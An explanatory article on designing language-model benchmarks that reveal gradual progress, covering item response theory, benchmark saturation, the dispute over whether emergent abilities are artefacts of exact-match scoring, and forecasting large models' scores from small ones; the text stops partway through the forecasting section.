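# Designing benchmarks that show gradual improvement in large language models

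## Why counting correct answers hides gradual progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Most benchmarks count each item as either right or wrong and report accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. MMLU, for years the most familiar example, scores models this way on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

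Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes a lot when a model improves on items close to its own level and hardly at all when the items are far too hard or far too easy. A model can therefore improve for a long time with almost no change in its score, then seem to improve suddenly. Some researchers have responded by extracting more information from existing tests, and others by building new tests that cover a wider range of difficulty.

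### How right-or-wrong scoring became standard

With right-or-wrong scoring, a short program can mark thousands of responses against a list of correct answers, and two laboratories that run the same program get figures they can compare. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) attributes the wide use of multiple-choice and short-answer questions to their objectivity and easy automatic scoring. It keeps to that format, with 2,500 expert-written questions whose answers a program can check. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, was the default test of general reasoning for several years. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) attributes part of that success to the fact that a few simple rules were enough to check every answer.

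For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) collected 14,767 papers, posted between January 2022 and August 2026, that introduced or updated an evaluation for language models. Wang used a language model to record how each evaluation scored its items. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers that compared responses with reference answers or computed a metric fell from 72.6% to 59.6%. The share that used AI judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, and the share that ran code or checked outcomes in a software environment rose from 16.9% to 28.4%. Human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. The shares overlap because one benchmark can use several methods.

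These categories do not match right-or-wrong scoring exactly. A metric can give a translation partial credit, and an AI judge can give a grade instead of a verdict, so Wang's figures show that automatic marking dominates but not how much of it is binary. Some of the labels may also be wrong. A check of 100 papers confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but it did not test whether the model had coded their scoring methods correctly. AI judging and outcome checks would still show growth if 5% of the labels in each period were wrong.

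*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes right-or-wrong accuracy as the main metric of most evaluations. One of its examples is SWE-bench, where models try to fix bugs in real software projects and a wrong fix scores zero, the same as "I don't know".

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out two further kinds of information that accuracy leaves out. Accuracy gives every question the same weight, whether nearly all models get it right or it sharply divides strong models from weak ones. Right-or-wrong marking also discards the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. If that probability rises from 5% to 40% but a wrong option is now at 45%, the model has learned a good deal but still scores zero on that question.

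### How much one answer can reveal

Designers of exams for people have long worked with this problem, and they describe it with an item response model, a statistical model that gives the chance of success on an item from the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits several versions to language models' answers on multilingual tests. The version with two item parameters is

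P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's slope. Ability and difficulty share one scale, whose zero point is set by convention. When θ equals b, the probability is one half, which is how *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) defines difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the probability rises with ability around that point. An item with a steep slope separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it, while some able models still get an item with a shallow slope wrong.

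Plotted against ability, P traces an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The steepness at any point is aP(1 − P), which measures how strongly the expected result responds to a small change in ability. A single right-or-wrong result also varies by chance, with a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the steepness and dividing by this variance gives the information that the item carries about ability:

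information = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information when P, the model's probability of answering correctly, is one half. With a slope of 1, that maximum is 0.25. For a model of ability 0 and an item of difficulty 5, P and the information are both about 0.0067, so nearly 38 such items give as much information as one item at the model's own level. Information adds up across items, and the error in an estimate of ability shrinks with the square root of the total. A steeper slope helps a great deal when an item's difficulty is near the model's ability but only modestly when it is far away, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* illustrates with items from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

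Estimating a and b well requires answers from many test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* notes that there may be only tens or hundreds of distinct language models to learn from, far fewer than the people who take a large exam. The estimates can therefore be rough, but the basic shape of the curve is enough to work out what happens to accuracy.

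### The same improvement on three tests

Three hypothetical benchmarks each have 200 items, all with a slope of 1. Within each benchmark, all items are equally difficult. A developer raises a model's ability from 0 to 1.

A change in accuracy means little until one compares it with the sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a model on a limited number of items. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n items. If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

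| Item difficulty | Accuracy at ability 0 | Accuracy at ability 1 | Gain (points) | Standard error of gain (points) | Gain ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The improvement is obvious on the middle test. On the hard test, the expected number of correct answers rises only from 1.3 to 3.6 out of 200, a change that luck alone could easily produce or wipe out. The easy test has the same problem, with expected mistakes falling from 3.6 to 1.3. This model scores near the floor of the hard test and near the ceiling of the easy test, where models of different ability get almost the same score.

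Resolution is the smallest difference in ability that a test can reliably detect. If "reliably" means a gain of at least 1.96 standard errors, the common 95% criterion, then the smallest detectable rise from ability 0 is about 0.4 on the middle test and about 1.7 on the hard test. The easy test cannot meet the criterion, because even a model that made no mistakes would score only 1.8 points, or 1.9 standard errors, higher than a model at ability 0. Adding items helps, but a test poorly matched to the model's ability needs many more of them. Detecting the rise from 0 to 1 takes about 33 items of difficulty 0 or about 730 items of difficulty 5.

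Guessing makes small gains on a hard test even harder to detect. A fuller version of the item response model adds a parameter c, the chance that a model with almost no ability gets the item right, so that P starts from c instead of zero. With four options and c = 0.25, accuracy on the hard test goes from 25.5% to 26.3%. The gain is now a fifth of its standard error, because lucky guesses add random variation unrelated to ability. Kazemi and colleagues found this weakness in BIG-Bench Hard, where 8 of the 23 tasks had two possible answers and another 5 had at most five options.

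Real benchmarks mix items of different difficulty, which reduces the contrast but doesn't remove it. Suppose that 20 of 200 items have difficulty 0 and the other 180 are far too hard for both versions of the model. The improvement that added 23 points on the middle test now adds 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.5. If the model keeps improving and reaches the level of the other 180 items, its score will rise sharply, and an observer who saw only the scores might conclude that something new had just happened inside the model. Researchers still disagree about whether some of the abrupt gains that have been called emergent abilities are of this kind.

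### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Developers of leading models run into a benchmark's ceiling more often than its floor. A benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and near 0 when the gap is large.

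By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Saturation was higher in the older group, as expected, but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. In a joint regression that also included format, language, popularity and other features, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation, which was higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with larger test sets.

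The link with size in the regression is not independent evidence that large tests last longer, because size is part of the index. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. This is partly a real advantage, since more items give better resolution, as the 200-item example shows.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated also depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Using the square root of 500, about 22, gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the gap and an index of 0.92. With all 500 items, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which the study's own bands would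 class as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full item counts for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks remained in the same band. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the number of benchmarks classed as saturated.

The index also ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench, a benchmark that its makers update regularly, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when top models bunch together below the ceiling, and they concede that this is often hard to distinguish from saturation because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index by type of task. Highly saturated mathematics tests all had top scores close to 100%, while most writing tests levelled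 off well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that a writing prompt leaves out much of what a reader's judgement depends on, so no model could score perfectly. Inconsistent marking would produce the same pattern, and in either case a model that scores 80% may have fewer than 20 points left to gain.

Models that tie on one benchmark may still differ on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiled published scores, most of them reported by the developers. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Choosing the top five on SWE-bench Verified guarantees some bunching on that test, which weakens the contrast, but the near-tie still did not mean that the models were equally able at other tasks.

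### How soon a harder test runs out

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one. After the best models passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, developers stopped including it in their reports, and Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of its 23 tasks with a more difficult one. They revised each task until two reference models both scored below 70% on it. On the finished benchmark, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which are pulled towards a model's lowest task scores. The new test left plenty of room for improvement, but it pushed the general-purpose models' scores towards zero.

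The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam went further and rejected any question that leading models could answer. This filter made low scores part of the design, and the best model in the original paper by Phan and colleagues scored 8%. They warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, as the item response model predicts. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, every reported score was still below 30% in September 2025. Akhtar and colleagues later found the top five models 11.4 points apart and gave the benchmark an index of 0.22, a sign that it was separating models well. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

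The first and last scores come from different conditions, including the use of tools, so the 66-point difference does not reflect better models alone. The way questions were selected probably raised later scores too. Some questions entered the test because a model failed them partly through bad luck, and a similar model would sometimes succeed on a second attempt. Even allowing generously for both effects, the best systems crossed most of the test's useful range in under two years.

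It is unclear how much further scores can rise, because some items have faults. *HLE-Verified* (2026) set out to check and revise the benchmark's questions and answers. When an answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error, which lowers the practical maximum score below 100%.

Rising scores may also reflect contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can reproduce them without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

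Phan and colleagues held back a private set of questions to detect such effects. A private set is useful for detection, but it may do little to delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only 4 of their 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with open-ended questions also did not take noticeably longer to saturate than multiple-choice ones.

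### What a test of gradual progress needs

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open research problems, Anwar and colleagues (2024) asked for evaluation measures "with higher resolution". Measuring an ability while it is still immature, they argued, would help developers better predict what future models will be able to do. Accuracy on a hard test is least informative at that stage.

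Such a measure needs a wide range of difficulty, so that the weakest and strongest models of interest each face some items they could plausibly either pass or fail. Replacing a test with a harder one shifts this range without widening it. The measure also needs low noise. More items reduce sampling error, and repeated attempts reduce the variation that arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *HLE-Verified*, for instance, averaged five attempts per question. Extra items and attempts cost money, especially when each item is a long programming task, so the choice of items matters as much as their number.

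The score should also move steadily with ability, without long flat stretches or sudden jumps. But a smooth curve is not enough to show that a measure is good. Anwar and colleagues caution that a quantity can change predictably as models grow without tracking the ability in question, and they found it unclear whether the progress measures proposed up to then tracked the abilities they were meant to measure.

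Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. One BIG-Bench Hard task shows how it can fail. In this task, a model must name the shape that a series of drawing commands would produce. Kazemi and colleagues noticed that whenever the series contained three line commands, the answer was "triangle". A model that picked up this pattern could steadily improve its score by counting commands, without understanding geometry any better.

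## Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Some of the best-known sudden gains in language models are in arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models pass a certain size, then climb well above it. The smaller models' scores alone give no reason to expect the climb.

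One of their main examples was GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. The models differ mostly in how many parameters they have, which are the values a model learns in training. On a mix of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures from Ganguli and colleagues for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

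If abilities really arrive like this, a developer could train a larger model and find that it had a dangerous skill that tests of smaller models had never shown. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues for a less alarming explanation, that the models' answers may improve smoothly while the scoring rule turns that improvement into a jump.

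### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, along curves that researchers call scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues used a simple one for illustration, in which the loss is (N/c)^α. Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability p that a single token is correct:

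p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. An exact-match rule, however, gives a point only if all L tokens of an answer are correct. If errors in different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, only replacements matter. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is

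wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

| Probability that a token is correct | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step down the table removes one wrong token on average, but the three steps add 3, 14 and 42 points of accuracy. Accuracy at the top of the table is also too low for an ordinary test to measure. A model that gets 30% of tokens right would have a 61% chance of scoring zero on 200 items, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

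Substituting the formula for p gives an accuracy of exp(−L(N/c)^α). On a graph of accuracy against model size, this is the one-token curve shifted toward larger models by a factor of L^(1/|α|). If α is −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. On a logarithmic size axis, the curve is equally steep but starts rising at a larger size. A set of models that covers the whole rise for one-token answers may therefore show a long flat stretch and a late rise for five-token answers, especially if the largest models are few and far apart in size.

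The figures for three-digit addition show how much the scoring scale matters. If each sum is treated as three digits that must all be right, the cube root of a model's accuracy gives the implied share of correct digits, which rises from 22% to 43% to 93% across the three models. For each doubling of model size, accuracy gained about 6 points between the two smaller models and 19 points between the two larger ones, so its growth sped up. Growth in the implied share of correct digits slowed, from 19 points per doubling to 13. But this is only arithmetic on the reported scores, and it assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right than p^L predicts. Finding out whether the digits really improved this way required counting the errors in the models' answers.

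### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored arithmetic outputs from the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Token edit distance, computed on the same outputs, improved steadily with size.

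They then kept accuracy as the score and generated more test problems. With the larger sample, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that the jump has gone. They argue that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the new accuracies on a logarithmic axis, which makes a steep rise look gentle, and that accuracy on longer answers still went from below 10% to nearly 100%. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no statistical measure of how well their formula fitted. Both criticisms are fair, but p^L predicts a steep rise on a linear axis. The extra data show only that the smaller models had some of the ability and that the original tests were too short to detect it. The four data points leave a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest models, so they cannot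 show how accuracy changes within that range.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on stored results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that includes the 23 in BIG-Bench Hard. They reasoned that if some abilities are inherently abrupt, the jumps should appear under any sensible metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics they examined. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

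The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other scores showed no jump. Berti and colleagues object to the cut-off used to arrive at the count of five metrics. By their account, a case had to have an "emergence score" above 100 to qualify. This score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump.

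In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt abilities by changing the metric in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that metrics produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models have none.

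### The Brier score

Token edit distance doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For these, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It compares the probability a model gives each option with the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The score is the sum of the squared differences across the options, averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect model scores 0.

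Unlike accuracy, the Brier score improves in the earlier example, where a model's probability for the correct option rises from 5% to 40% while a wrong option stays ahead at 45%. If the wrong options start at 85%, 5% and 5% and end at 45%, 10% and 5%, the score improves from 1.63 to 0.58. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown sudden gains, the gains became gradual.

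Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pointed out a flaw in this use of the score. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts full confidence in A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so the improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 comes entirely from giving up unjustified confidence. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model knows some of the answers.

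Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They guessed from the low values on the graphs that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. In that case, random answers would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. If they are right, most of the smooth improvement was among models that still did no better than chance, and the graphs are as much evidence for Wei and colleagues' view as against it.

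### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Before Schaeffer and colleagues wrote, Wei and colleagues had examined the role of metrics by re-scoring three BIG-Bench tasks that call for a written answer. They used every metric the benchmark provided, including several that give partial credit, and the jumps appeared under all of them. However, BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text, are weak evidence, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that both can fall sharply when the rate of token errors rises only slightly. BLEU, for example, multiplies together the shares of matching phrases of different lengths, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. This objection does not cover BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity under which the jumps also appeared.

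Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss had been improving while the ordinary score was still near chance, so there was progress that the score did not show. But on the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options at first moved together, and they separated only at a certain model size, where performance also rose substantially. Some of the earlier progress therefore had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

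Du and colleagues produced the most direct challenge by training three models of their own, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested saved versions from throughout training on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

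They then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. The threshold remained. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but not below the level of guessing. This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a threshold. However, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping once the loss fell below 2.2. The threshold may also change with the training data, because losses on different datasets are not directly comparable.

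Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat average score can hide large changes. They tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, judged by the smaller models' results. Their metric was a variant of the Brier score that ignores how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose steadily, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out at smaller sizes, and the overall score rose sharply once both groups began to improve together. Wu and Lo saw versions of this pattern on six multiple-choice tasks.

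One of the hard questions suggests why larger models can do worse for a time. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from" and where to, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave 18% probability to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model can make this mistake only after it has learned something about heat, and it can't avoid the mistake until it also learns something about negation.

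Wu and Lo's metric did not settle the original question. It made the rise on a set of Persian questions smooth, but MMLU and an arithmetic task still showed a sharp increase. Wu and Lo sorted questions by the results of the same small models whose trends they plotted, so chance may exaggerate the difference between their groups. But chance would not easily explain why performance on the easy group rises, falls and rises again.

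### Wrong digits and wrong answers

Berti and colleagues conclude that token edit distance rewards answers that look similar to the correct one over answers that are close in value. They give the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, while one that answers 9699 has three digits wrong but is off by only 25.

Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating a budget would much prefer 9699. A researcher who wants to know how far a model has learned to add column by column might prefer 2724, which has three columns right. Both answers are useless to someone who needs the exact total. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality jump in the same way.

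In a preliminary analysis, Wu and Lo tested token edit distance on a BIG-Bench task where models unscramble the letters of a word. For all but the smallest models, the average distance was about the same for easy, medium and hard items, and models sometimes did better on the harder group. The distance was also only weakly related to exact-match accuracy. A model can get closer to the right string by copying more of the letters it was shown, without being any nearer to finding the word. Wu and Lo also compared answers by their similarity in a separate model's internal representation. This measure separated the difficulty levels well, but it also tracked exact-match accuracy poorly. These results come from one dataset, and unscrambling words may be an especially bad case for partial credit. Wei and colleagues had left the same task out of their comparison of metrics because they considered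 exact match the only sensible metric for it.

### Tasks that need many skills at once

The formula p^L applies to tasks that combine several skills as well as to strings of tokens. To fix a bug, for example, a model has to find the right file, understand the fault, write a correction and avoid breaking anything else. If a task needs ten such skills and the model succeeds at each independently with probability s, it completes the task with probability s^10. As s improves gradually from 60% to 80% to 95%, the task goes from almost impossible to more likely than not, with success rates of 0.6%, 11% and 60%.

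This may help answer an objection by Wei and colleagues, who noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where a model does not have to get a long string right and partial credit has no obvious role. Choosing the right letter may still require several steps that the answer does not show, such as recalling a fact, noticing a negation and applying a rule. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, accuracy on the task rises more gradually. If they always do, it improves exactly as fast as accuracy on each step.

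Here the model's usefulness really does jump, even if no single skill does, because a program that almost works may be useless. Re-scoring the final answers will not always reveal the earlier progress, since a failed attempt may show no sign of the nine skills that worked. Researchers have to test the skills separately or give points for the parts that were finished, as rubrics for long tasks do.

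Individual skills might also appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that language consists of many separate subtasks, called quanta, and that larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs a particular combination of quanta would become possible only once a network had learned them all. Schaeffer and colleagues find the hypothesis interesting but think it needs more study. They also discuss a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that scaling curves contain breaks. They say this proposal and their own account could both be true, with some jumps coming from the model and others from the metric.

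### Choosing a metric before seeing the curve

Anwar and colleagues warned that a metric can change smoothly without tracking the ability of interest, and the fall in Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 is an example. One way to check a smooth metric is to see whether it predicts accuracy in models good enough to have measurable accuracy. Wu and Lo's variant of the Brier score passed this check, with a nearly linear relation to accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, but token edit distance on scrambled words failed. It also helps to mark the score expected from guessing on the graph, so that nobody counts gains that are still worse than guessing.

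Researchers should choose the metric before they see the results. BIG-Bench alone has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives tens of thousands of possible curves. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some will look abrupt by chance. By the same logic, some will look smooth by chance, so a researcher who tries metrics until the jump disappears has learned little about the model. If exact match is the outcome that matters, it can stay as the main score, but then the test needs enough items to measure very low success rates.

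### The dispute in 2026

Recent papers still describe emergence differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics, and it cites later work that uses such metrics to forecast large models' results from those of small ones. There is no longer serious doubt that exact-match scoring can delay and exaggerate a rise. There is less support for the stronger claim that every jump would vanish under a better metric.

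Berti and colleagues report several studies that bear on whether sudden jumps in ability come only from the choice of score. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. These transitions appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, as is normal with expensive models, could therefore see a jump or a gentle slope depending on luck. Zhao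 and colleagues also found the two clusters under a continuous score when they partly reset and retrained larger language models.

Sun and Wang (2025) seemingly found the opposite. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and saw no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Both findings can be true if different models make the jump at different sizes, because an average over thousands of models would then rise gradually, as the probability of success did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

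Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no curve of scores, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. They say researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism that has formed inside the network and explains the new behaviour without reference to individual parameters. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard, and by their account most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not yet been tested this way.

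## Forecasting a large model's test scores from small models

If a measure picks up real progress while accuracy is still near zero, its values for small models should help predict how well a much larger model will do. Making such a prediction is a harder test of the measure than fitting a smooth curve afterwards, because the forecaster has to commit to a number before seeing the result. Developers also want these forecasts because large training runs are expensive.

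### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind before it had finished training GPT-4. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, where a program checks each answer by running it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting this formula to smaller models:

−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the probability that one attempt solves a given problem. C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and α and k are positive constants. The formula has the same form as the one for a single token in the arithmetic example, where the negative logarithm of the probability of success was a power of model size. It becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which makes it easy to extend.

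Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes progress on hard problems easier to see. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 50% on one problem and 0.1% on another. If the second rate rises to 1%, the ordinary average barely changes, from 25.05% to 25.5%. The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm, roughly triples from 2.2% to 7.1%.

But zero has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The graph in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers 23 problems from the third-easiest group. A curve fitted to models with up to 1,000 times less compute accurately predicted GPT-4's result on these problems. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than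 expected.

OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended, which makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted later. OpenAI had to drop the problems that smaller models never solved, so the predictions don't show when a model will start to solve them. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not release the smaller models or the details of its method.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

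Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, set out to forecast a large model's scores from small models openly, and to measure very low pass rates. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 on every HumanEval problem. If it attempts each of the 164 problems once, it has a 98.4% chance (0.9999^164) of solving none. A model with twice the pass rate would still score zero 96.8% of the time, so the test would almost never show that it was better.

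Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until r of them pass, with r usually set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

PU = r/K

If the true pass rate on every problem is 1 in 10,000, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, so the whole test requires about 1.6 million answers instead of 164. Easier problems take far fewer attempts because sampling stops at the first success. Hu and colleagues set a limit of about 100,000 attempts per problem, so pass rates far below 1 in 100,000 still usually come out as zero.

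Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable, but it is too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected estimate is about 9 in 10,000, because an occasional early success produces a very large value. At a true rate of 1 in 10, the expected estimate is only about 2.6 times the true rate, so the bias makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 largely removes the bias but requires more sampling.

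To test their forecasts, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They fitted the formula PU = exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, to all but the largest model. They based one forecast on the average pass rate on the whole test. For the other, they fitted a curve to each problem and averaged the results, also using the loss on the correct answer when small models had too few successes.

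| Test | Training data | Measured pass rate | Whole-test forecast | Problem-by-problem forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

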